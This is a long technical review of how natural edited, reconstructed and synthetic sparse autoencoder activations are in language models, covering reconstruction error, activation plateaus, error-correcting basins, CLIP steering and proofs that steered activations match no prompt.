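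Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large by comparison. That removes the main reason to think reconstructions are especially harmful, but it doesn't show that they are natural. Adding a mixture to x also produces a vector that may be far from anything the model computes on text, so the experiment compares one artificial activation with another. It also doesn't compare the overall distribution of reconstructions with that of natural activations, as measures such as the Fréchet distance do.

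A small change in the predictions doesn't show that the model processes the reconstruction natively either. *End-to-end* SAEs are trained to minimize the change in the model's predictions instead of the distance between x and x̂. As Lee and Heimersheim note, their reconstructions tend to be far from the originals but change the predictions little, and the network may reach those predictions by a different computational path. One variant therefore also penalizes differences in the activations of later layers.

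### Extreme lengths and improved predictions

These experiments tested one small model, and more recent work has found problems that an average over tokens can hide. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) sorts tokens by the length of their activations. A standard SAE and a redesigned one did equally well on the shorter three quarters, but in the longest quarter the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, which is the opposite of shrinkage. Their squared error was 185 times the variance of the activations. Another group's SAE had a similar problem. The paper attributes the excess length to the encoder, which multiplies the activation by fixed weights and so produces larger latent values for longer activations.

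Later layers rescale their input before using it, so excess length alone may not harm the predictions much. But any distance-based test of typicality would place these reconstructions far outside the natural range, even though their codes come from real text.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the swap can improve the model's predictions. With at least 56 active latents, its reconstructions gave a lower loss on the true next token than the original activations did. All the comparison SAEs gave a higher loss. The method selects which layer to reconstruct, and it might have used the correct next token to do so. When it selected the layer using only the model's own top prediction, the loss still fell, by 0.206.

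A lower loss means that the model's predictions have improved, but also that they differ from the original ones. By Gurnee's measure, this change is a disturbance. It matters for work that studies the model running on reconstructions as a stand-in for the original, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does in a framework for certifying how faithful SAEs are.

### How much of the error is predictable

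The part of activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct is known as dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of it is predictable, unlike random noise, which a decoded activation could do without. They used public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all far larger than GPT-2 small.

They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations so that Bx predicted the error e as closely as possible, then tested it on 97,000 others. The prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in typical cases. Predictions of only the error's squared length were better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance, and over 90% in many cases. Predictions from the token, the length of the activation or the number of active latents were much worse in most layers.

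Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this result. Gemma's reconstructions were about 10% too short. If that were their only flaw, the error would be 0.1x, which a matrix can predict perfectly from the activation x. But the predicted error would then point in the same direction as x, and its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

A simple account of what the error contains could explain why its length is predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of features missing from the dictionary, whose directions are perpendicular unit vectors y_i, and that each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength s_i. The squared length of the error is then the sum of s_i² over the active features. The dot product of the error with the vector a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … equals the same sum, so a linear prediction of the squared length is perfect. Real features vary in strength and are not quite perpendicular, which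 makes the prediction less exact.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = (features not yet learned) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

Dense(x) is the part of the activation that a few directions cannot capture, such as noise or nonlinear features. Introduced(x) is the error the SAE makes in representing the features it has learned, for example by getting their values or directions wrong. They suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error, Bx, is mostly missing features and dense structure, while the remainder, e − Bx, is mostly introduced error.

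They tested this on artificial data whose components were known. They treated reconstructions as activations, removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise before or after passing the vectors through the SAE again. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before the SAE pass, and the estimated introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the noise added after it. The method failed on data built from random directions instead of real latents, so its success depends on the structure of the dictionary.

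### Bigger dictionaries and the nonlinear remainder

A larger dictionary should learn more of the missing features. Engels and colleagues found that the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers the rest fell somewhat. Large and small SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. If these trends continue, even a very wide dictionary will leave some error of both kinds.

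Three tests support the idea that the nonlinear remainder differs in kind from the linear part. Its squared length was harder to predict from the activation than the linear part's, as one would expect if the remainder contained fewer ordinary features. A new SAE trained on the remainder left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. The remainder SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so leaving out the remainder also hurts the model's performance.

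A better encoder didn't help much. Searching for a better code for each activation, with the same dictionary and number of latents, cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAE reconstructions from the preceding attention and feed-forward components predicted up to about 10% of the total error, which suggests that some of the missing information is available elsewhere in the network.

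### Removing the error from a grammatical computation

Even if structure is predictable, the model might not use it. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues looked at a case where the model does seem to use it. In "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B has to predict a verb that agrees with "girls", not "assistants". They started from a *circuit*, a map of this computation whose nodes are SAE latents and the reconstruction errors at each layer.

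They measured how well the model did with some nodes disabled, using

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the full model, C is the model with the selected nodes disabled, and ∅ is the model with every node disabled. F is 1 if the preference survives intact and 0 if nothing specific to the prompt remains. They kept only prompts on which the full model was confident, because otherwise the denominator could be close to zero and produce wild scores.

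When the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, F fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, without restoring the errors, and F rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. So most of the drop in F came from the model's failure to compute a small set of later latents.

There are at least two explanations. The errors may contain information that the model needs to compute those latents. The researchers favour a version of this, in which the model builds up a feature over several layers and SAEs trained on single layers miss the intermediate steps. Alternatively, a commenter on the post suggests that the errors may just keep the activation in the range that later layers can handle. Without them, the later layers would receive an unfamiliar input and fail to compute the latents,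 even if the errors contain no information about the grammar.

Some evidence favours the first explanation. Copying the errors from a run with the opposite grammatical number pushed the model toward the other verb form, which an error without information about the prompt could not do. In separate tests, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict facts about a sentence from the error alone, and these worked, although classifiers that used the full activation did better once properly trained. But the two explanations could both be partly true. The commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part restored the computation, that would support the second explanation, provided Engels and colleagues are right about what this part contains.

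Deleting the errors gave mixed results compared with replacing them with their average. When the researchers restored 100 latents in layers 16 to 19, the model recovered fully with the errors deleted, but not with average errors. When they restored nothing and disabled the errors in only a few layers at a time, deletion did more harm than averaging. Neither zero nor the average is a reliably neutral substitute for an activation's own error.

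### The error that belongs to an edited code

The same problem is more acute for an optimized code. If the decoder's output goes straight into the model, the activation contains only what the chosen latents contribute, so it has no dark matter. Natural activations contain a good deal of it, possibly as much as 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The usual remedy is to add back the original error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this doesn't ensure the edited activation is within the natural distribution. One reason is that the restored error comes from the old activation, while the new code describes a different state.

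Suppose a model's activations on French text have values of 10 and 5 along two perpendicular directions, and its activations on English text are zero along both. The dictionary has a latent for the first direction only, so the SAE reconstructs French as (10, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 5). If a researcher sets the latent to 10 on English text, the result is (10, 0), even if they add the original error back, because the error for English is zero. This result is a distance of 5 from the natural French activation, (10, 5).

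If the researcher instead turns the latent off on French text and restores the error, the result is (0, 5), which matches neither French nor English activations. Leaving out the error gives (0, 0), a natural English activation. So in this case, restoring the error makes the result less natural.

In general, suppose that some natural activation has the edited code and that its error is e*. Leaving out the error puts the edited activation at a distance of ‖e*‖ from it, and restoring the old error e puts it at a distance of ‖e − e*‖. If the two errors have equal length and cosine similarity c, then

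‖e − e*‖² = 2(1 − c)‖e*‖²

Restoring the old error therefore brings the activation closer only if c is greater than ½. This is likely for a small change to one latent. If a search has moved the code a long way, the two errors may have little in common, and if they are perpendicular, restoring the old one increases the distance by about 41%. The restored activation may still have a more normal length, so whether to restore the error depends on how typicality is measured.

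*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a measurement suggesting that reconstruction errors can change a lot even between similar states. It compares a base model with further-trained versions on the same 12,800 tokens. The SAE left only about 6% of the variance unexplained. Yet after reinforcement learning, the change in the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of just 0.26 with the true change in the activation, and 3.0 times its squared length. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 0.32 and 1.9.

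The error includes anything the reconstruction misses from the true change or adds to it. Taking the average figures at face value, the error changed by about 1.8 times the length of the true change after reinforcement learning and 1.4 times after fine-tuning. Anyone who keeps the error fixed during an edit is assuming that it doesn't change. The figures may not apply to steering, because they come from changes to the model's weights rather than its input, but they show that a reconstruction with a small error can still represent differences inaccurately.

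A more natural edit might predict the error that goes with the new code. In the French example, the missing value is always half the latent's value, so a linear rule fitted to real text would add the missing 5. Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps like this to analyse errors, not to repair edits. Their results suggest such a rule could recover part of the error, but it would be least reliable for codes unlike those it was fitted to, including many optimized ones.

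### Perfect reconstruction with unnatural edits

Even an SAE without any reconstruction error can decode edited codes to very unnatural vectors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Let u be a direction perpendicular to v, and take two latents with the decoder directions

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

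d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

To reconstruct an activation of length 1 along v, the SAE sets both latents to 1/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, and the reconstruction is perfect for any angle θ below 90°.

If cos θ is 0.1, both latents have a value of 5. Switching one off leaves a vector of length about 5, almost perpendicular to every natural activation. As θ approaches 90°, the length of this leftover vector grows without limit, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Adding back the original reconstruction error changes nothing, because that error is zero.

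The two decoder directions in this example have a cosine similarity of −0.98, and real dictionaries can contain pairs fairly close to this. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* found two latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a cosine similarity of −0.82. They rarely fired together in the prompts studied, so they were not cancelling each other there, but measuring reconstruction quality would not detect such cancellation.

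### Reconstruction quality and steering in CLIP

Reconstruction error helps predict when one form of steering will fail. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested SAEs on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written labels. Their method, VS2, encodes an image's final-layer activation, multiplies all active latents by a factor γ greater than 1, and decodes the result. It then subtracts the ordinary reconstruction, adds λ times the difference to the original activation, and rescales the result to the original activation's length.

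Here are the accuracies for the smaller of two CLIP models, on general images (CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and bird species (CUB-200):

| Final-layer activation | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07% | 51.76% | 56.64% |
| Reconstruction | 58.22% | 48.08% | 36.33% |
| Reconstruction with stronger latents | 62.69% | 49.41% | 39.49% |
| VS2 | 64.52% | 52.69% | 58.14% |

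Replacing the activation with its reconstruction lost up to 20 percentage points, while adding the decoded difference to the original gave a small gain on every dataset. The algebra helps explain the contrast. With α = λ(γ − 1), the steered activation before rescaling is

x + α(x − b) − αe

where b is the decoder's constant vector, which is close to the average activation. The first two terms stretch the activation away from the average, emphasizing whatever is distinctive about the image. The SAE affects the result only through b and the error, so one that reconstructed perfectly would reduce VS2 to plain stretching, for which a researcher needs only the average activation.

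The harmful term grows with the reconstruction error. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured this error as a ratio to the activation's squared distance from the average activation. They trained one SAE on all three datasets together. Steering with it raised accuracy by 3.56 points on CIFAR-100, where the ratio was about 0.21, and by 3.09 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was about 0.44. On the bird images, the ratio was about 1.93, which is worse than using the average as the reconstruction, and accuracy fell by 2.95 points.

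These datasets differ in many other ways, but comparisons on the same images show the same pattern. Steering with the shared SAE, which was not trained on aircraft pictures, reduced accuracy on them from 24.87% to 18.57%. Steering with an SAE trained on unlabelled aircraft pictures raised accuracy from the same baseline to 27.69%.

The researchers therefore added a gate that skips steering for any image whose error exceeds a threshold. At the strictest setting, the gate blocked steering on all the aircraft images, which restored the original accuracy. But it also blocked steering on every food image, where ungated steering gave a small improvement. On satellite images, the gate allowed steering on 54% of the images, and accuracy was 30.39%, slightly lower than with steering on all of them (30.76%) or none (31.61%). A large error is therefore useful for flagging a whole dataset but imprecise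 for deciding which individual images to skip.

VS2 also provides little evidence about whether CLIP processes edited activations the way it processes natural ones. It edits the final layer, after which CLIP does almost no computation before comparing the image with the labels. The same edit in an early layer would have more opportunity to cause unusual behavior in later layers.

### Steering vectors as SAE inputs

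Researchers have also used SAEs to encode steering vectors instead of natural activations, to find out which latents make up the vectors. Steering vectors lack the length and the constant components of real activations, and *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* shows that this badly distorts the result in Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers built a steering vector for *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, by averaging the difference in activations across 340 pairs of prompts. In each pair, only one prompt ended with a corrigible answer. When they encoded the vector, the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's own constants. The strongest latent was number 4888, with a value of 95.04, but it was also the strongest when they encoded a vector of zeros, with 89.06. The second strongest latent was also the same for both, with 36.34 for the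 steering vector and 35.94 for the zeros.

For latent 4888, the constant is 86.20. Real activations have a large negative component along this latent's encoder direction whatever the text, and the constant normally cancels it, leaving the latent near zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared component, so nothing cancels the constant.

A separate problem is that the encoder cannot output negative values. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the corrigible answer, so the steering vector should reduce them. The encoder outputs zero for these latents, and it can also activate a latent that points the opposite way. For example, the steering vector had a negative component along latent 14004, and the encoder instead activated latent 3517, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with 14004 but rarely fired on the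 prompts themselves.

The paper proposes encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting their codes. Every input to the SAE would then be natural, and the differences could be negative. But each subtraction involves two reconstruction errors, which can obscure a small difference, as in the comparison between base and fine-tuned models. Averaging over many pairs would reduce errors that vary randomly between pairs, but it would not remove the linearly predictable part. If the error for an activation x includes Bx, the average difference v loses Bv regardless of the number of pairs.

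## Activations assembled from latents in GPT-2

Gurnee's reconstructions came from codes that the encoder had assigned to real text, but an optimized code has no such origin. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations in GPT-2 small from latents chosen by a rule instead of by the encoder. A small change to a natural activation barely affects the model's later layers, while a somewhat larger change affects them abruptly, and the researchers used this peculiarity to judge the synthetic activations.

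### Interference and error correction

A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. When the model reads one feature by taking a dot product with its direction, other active features add a small unwanted amount to the result, called interference.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. One layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The results are approximate, and the errors could build up in a deep network, so their construction for deep networks includes layers that correct errors.

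For a feature that should be either 0 or 1, a simple correction would be

c(u) = 2·ReLU(u − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(u − 0.75)

where u is the reading. The function returns 0 for any reading up to 0.25 and 1 for any reading from 0.75 upward. In between, the output rises twice as fast as the reading. The correction therefore creates flat stretches with a steep jump between them.

It also makes the effect of a change depend on its direction. Suppose 100 features have perpendicular directions and are all off. A change of length 0.5 along one of them raises that feature's reading to 0.5, which gets through. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 100 raises each reading to only 0.05, and the correction removes the whole change.

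### Plateaus and sensitive directions

Stefan Heimersheim looked for both effects in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). The experiment took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, after the first of the model's 12 layers, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When the experiment started instead from a random vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

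Heimersheim then started from real activations and moved toward either another real activation or a random point. The model's predictions changed earlier on the way to the real activation. Error correction could explain this *directional sensitivity* if two real activations differ in relatively few features, which would make the change too concentrated for the model to correct.

Heimersheim later lost confidence in the second result because the gap between real and random targets nearly disappeared when using Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures, which do not erase the starting activation. The plateaus do not depend on that comparison, but Heimersheim warns that they may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations, which many theories would predict.

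Plateaus also occur outside GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line between pairs of real activations in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. In trained models, it typically stayed almost the same, jumped, and then stayed almost the same again. They call the flat areas *stable regions*. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

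They suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. The output jumped between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", but changed almost evenly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In a larger comparison, however, the pairs with the most even change always ended in the same token, even when the texts were otherwise unrelated, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so regions at this depth may separate tokens more than meanings.

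### Three recipes for a made-up code

Giglemiani and colleagues used the same layer, token position and text length (ten tokens) as Heimersheim. Each of their recipes encodes a real activation, then moves the values of its active latents, unchanged, to different latents. The made-up codes are therefore as sparse as real ones, which have about 21 active latents on average.

The simplest method picks the new latents at random. The second replaces each latent with one of the ten whose firing frequencies are closest to its own.

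The third also controls the angles between decoder directions. It first replaces the strongest latent, which accounts for about half of a typical code's total. From 100 latents that fire about as often, it picks the one whose cosine similarity with the original is closest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations. It then replaces each of the other latents with one whose angle to the new strongest latent is the same as the replaced latent's angle to the original strongest latent.

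The angles matter because latents that are active together on real text tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29. At that similarity, 21 latents with a value of 1 and decoder directions of length 1 would add up to a vector of length 12, compared with 4.6 if they were perpendicular. The difference is smaller in real codes, where one latent dominates, but a recipe that ignores angles can still produce a vector with the wrong length.

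### The sensitivity test

The researchers used each decoded vector as a target. From a real activation A, they moved toward it in up to 100 steps:

A(n) = A + 0.5·n·D

where D is a vector of length 1 pointing from A to the target. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its original value. They chose this distance over the KL divergence of the predictions because the KL divergence can produce a step-like curve even when the final layer changes in a straight line.

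For each path, they recorded the step at which the distance rose most steeply. They compared the distribution of these steps with the distribution for real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Target | Mean step of steepest change | Difference from real targets |
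|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 0.02 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

Matching the angles brought the made-up codes most of the way from random points to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues take this as evidence against the "bag of latents" view that any handful of latents makes a realistic activation.

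But some of the improvement comes from distance. The rule for choosing the strongest latent puts the angle-matched targets closer to A, and the output tends to change sooner on the way to a nearby target. In a second version of the test, the researchers divided each path into 100 equal steps, whatever its length. The output then changed most steeply at step 51.7 for real targets, 55.7 for targets matched on frequency and angles, 57.1 for those matched only on frequency, and 64.9 for random points.

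Random latents scored 55.3 in this version, slightly closer to real targets than either matched recipe. The paper describes the matched recipes as better than random latents here, which is inconsistent with its own figures. Dropping the 0.42 rule while keeping the other angles gave the best made-up codes, at 54.5. All the recipes still came closer to real activations than random points did, but much of the angle-matched recipe's large advantage in the first version seems to come from distance.

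### The missing plateaus

The sensitivity test also reveals little about the made-up activation itself, because the steepest change comes about halfway along the path, where about half of the real activation remains.

A second test starts at the made-up activation, moves toward a random point, and records the step at which the final-layer distance first exceeds 20. A late step means a wide, flat plateau. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Plateaus around the angle-matched activations looked about the same as those around random points, and the output changed fastest around the frequency-matched activations.

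Made-up codes with the right structure can do well on the sensitivity test and still lack the plateaus of real activations. The most likely cause is the choice of latents. The recipes did not control which latents fire together, and even the angle-matched codes did not closely reproduce the range of angles found in real codes. The decoder is not the cause, because SAE reconstructions pass through the same decoder and do have plateaus. Those reconstructions also lack dark matter, so its absence cannot be the main cause.

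The random points match real activations in mean and covariance, so they show that an activation can be typical by one measure and still get a different response from the model. But a missing plateau does not prove that the later layers use a hidden pathway, because a small change to a natural activation near the border of a stable region could also change the output.

### Latents that come in combinations

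Real codes depend on how words are combined, even in very simple phrases. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) encoded nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added compatible adjectives such as "yellow". This typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, and more adjectives switched off more latents. If latents worked like a list of properties, the noun would have kept its latents and gained some for the adjective.

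In a TopK SAE, some loss is inevitable, because each new latent must displace an old one. But the pattern was broadly the same across the types of SAE tested, including one designed to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Many of the lost latents had been active on the noun in earlier layers, so the model had not necessarily discarded the information. Still, a code for "yellow shovel" built by combining the latents for the two words would include many that are off in the real code.

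The effects of latents on behavior don't simply add up either, even though the decoder adds their vectors. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of the 16 strongest latents at one token and tried to predict the model's response from the effect of each latent alone. Across 57 combinations of model, layer and task, the prediction was never perfect, though the error was often small. In the 18 main settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.978, or 0.996 when the prediction also included interactions between pairs of latents.

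Predictions were much worse in a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The effects of individual latents predicted the ranking of combined edits with a correlation of 0.587, and including pairs of latents raised it to 0.779. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that removing latents from a real code disturbs its combinations less than adding new latents does.

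Optimizing a code by adding up the known effects of single latents may therefore mispredict their combined effect. Running the model on each candidate measures that effect correctly, but the search may still choose a combination that no text produces. The decoder detects neither problem. If it matters that the combinations occur in text, the search objective has to account for this, for example by penalizing latents that rarely fire together.

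The GPT-2 experiment changed activations more than most steering does, since it replaced every active latent and kept nothing of the original activation. Heimersheim had proposed a test closer to steering, which would add or remove a few latents in a real activation and check whether the plateau remains. One could check an optimized code the same way, by decoding it, making small random changes to the resulting activation, and seeing whether the output stays as steady as it does around real activations.

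### Which directions larger models correct

Giglemiani and colleagues tested only one early layer of a small model and edited only the last token of short texts. Their results might not hold for larger models or for edits at every position.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) studies plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It tests whether a model responds more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. If error correction protects features, the mixture should have less effect, because only part of it lies along each feature.

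They rotated an activation at layer 2 without changing its length and measured the response near the end of the model. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which the response crosses a threshold. They found this angle for two directions separately and for a range of mixtures of the two, taking the median response over 30 short texts. They then fitted the exponent p in

(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1

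Here a and b are the parts of the change along each direction when the plateau breaks, and a₁ and b₁ are the amounts needed to break it along each direction alone. If p is 2, the mixtures trace an ellipse, and neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger change than either direction alone. As p approaches infinity, each direction acts as if it had an independent threshold.

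An exponent of 2 could not protect features in superposition, because the response would then depend on a quadratic form. A quadratic form has at most as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, and superposition involves many more features than that.

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average differences between paired prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
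| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO: found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive directions represent concepts such as gender, wealth or the French language. Like the SAE and MELBO directions, they stood out from their own mixtures, while the three controls did not. One control was principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, so large natural variation is not enough to make a direction stand out. This suggests that the model corrects mixed or generic changes more strongly than changes along a single feature.

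The effect is small for any one pair. Under the formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive SAE directions must be only about 4% larger than a change along one of them to break the plateau. If the formula also held for 50 such directions, the mixture would have to be 27% larger. An optimized code that spreads its change over many latents might therefore have less effect than the length of that change suggests, though the study fitted the formula only to pairs.

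The researchers think the model's true features have higher exponents than contrastive and SAE directions, which only approximate those features. In a toy network whose features they knew, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the exact ones. In Gemma, rotating contrastive directions toward random ones likewise lowered p steadily from 2.4 to 2.

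The result for contrastive directions held in all six models, at later layers and at other token positions. The evidence for SAEs is narrower, since it comes from the 33 most active latents of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B and does not cover the rare latents that a search might select. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that some directions with a high p do not otherwise behave like features, and they acknowledge that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction. For example, later layers may push activations back toward a curved surface of natural ones without using fixed feature directions.

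Every test also began at a real activation. The exponent shows that the model is especially responsive to certain decoder directions, but it does not show that moving far along one of them, or along several together, produces a natural activation.

### Natural activations in separate basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined larger models at the synthetic points themselves, though they did not build the points from SAE latents. They made three kinds of synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The first kind pointed in random directions and resembled real activations only in length. They drew the second from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. For the third, they shuffled each coordinate separately among real activations, which put real values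 into artificial combinations.

They drew a circle through two activations, passed its points through several layers, and measured where the layers stretched it. Natural, normally distributed and shuffled activations all lay in basins, which are areas with little stretching, where small changes stay small. Two natural activations lay in separate basins with a strongly stretched barrier between them, while two normally distributed or two shuffled activations generally shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

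This complicates the plateau test, because the output of these models can also stay fairly steady around a synthetic activation. A better test of an optimized code might be whether a barrier separates it from unrelated natural activations.

The models also seemed to make synthetic activations more natural as they processed them. Natural activations generally get longer from layer to layer, but the normally distributed and shuffled ones tended to shrink at many layers. After more layers, the growth rate of these synthetic activations approached the natural one. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as later layers moving the activations into natural regions. If they are right, a model could produce coherent text from an unnatural edit because later layers had partly repaired it. However, a similar growth rate is only indirect evidence of repair, and an activation could reach a natural region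 that has little to do with the original text or the purpose of the edit.

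## The proof that no prompt reproduces a steered activation

Experiments on plateaus and basins show how a model responds to an unnatural activation, but not whether some prompt could have produced it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. "Non-surjective" means that some activations don't correspond to any prompt. "Almost surely" means that exceptions are possible but have probability zero.

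### Why different prompts give different activations

The argument starts from the list of all possible prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points out that this list is finite if prompts have a maximum length. Without a maximum, the list is infinite, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls countable. In both cases, the activations that prompts produce take up no volume in activation space.

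The proof also builds on a theorem from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. For two prompts s and s′, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ is the model's weights and r(s; θ) is the last-token activation. The two prompts collide when h is zero.

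If the model uses smooth components, h is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So a single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations shows that almost all choices do. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off every layer, so that the activation is just the last token's embedding. If the prompts first differ at an earlier token, they set one attention head to copy information from that token to the last position.

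Random initialization therefore avoids collisions with probability one. A gradient descent step cannot map a set of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume, so training preserves this property. The theorem is stated for plain and mini-batch gradient descent, not for the adaptive optimizers, such as Adam, that developers usually use. It also excludes components with sharp corners, such as ReLU, and assumes that weights and activations are exact real numbers.

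Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that produced the same activation in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

### Random, averaged and adversarial vectors

Even if different prompts have different activations, adding a steering vector to one prompt's activation could still produce exactly the activation of another prompt. Mishra and colleagues rule this out for three kinds of vector, each added at every token position.

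The simplest case is a random steering vector v. Adding v to a natural activation x produces another natural activation y only if v = y − x. There are only countably many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, almost surely equals none of them.

Researchers don't usually steer with random vectors. They take two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. This difference-of-means vector depends on the weights, so nobody can treat it as an independent random draw. Mishra and colleagues instead fix the two sets of prompts and apply the analytic argument to

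g(θ) = ‖r′(θ) − r(θ) − v(θ)‖²

where r is the activation before steering and r′ is the natural activation it might land on. Again they need only one choice of weights for which g is not zero. To find it, they assume that each set contains at least two prompts, that some prompt in one set differs in length from some prompt in the other, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. These conditions exclude contrived cases. If each set held only one of the two prompts under comparison, for example, the steering vector would be exactly the difference between them.

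The paper describes its conditions on lengths and tokens as true of all practical prompt sets, but the token condition looks doubtful. Chat models typically wrap every request in the same opening and closing markers, so some positions hold the same token in every prompt. This probably doesn't threaten the conclusion, because whatever both sets share tends to cancel when you subtract one average from the other. But the proof as written doesn't quite cover the usual way of extracting these vectors.

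An adversary could cause a collision by setting v to the difference between two natural activations. The third theorem shows that the match almost surely fails at the next token, because v would also have to equal the difference between the two prompts' activations there.

This last result depends on using the same vector at every position. Someone who chose a separate vector for each position could copy another prompt's activations in full. Clamping and replacement change activations by different amounts at different tokens, so the theorems don't directly apply to them.

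### Extending the argument to SAE codes

The counting argument from Mishra and colleagues can be extended to SAE codes, though they prove nothing about SAE codes themselves. As the clamped value c varies, the edited activation x + (c − z_i)d_i moves along a line. There are only countably many natural activations, so at most countably many points on this line are natural, and almost every value of c gives an activation that no prompt can produce.

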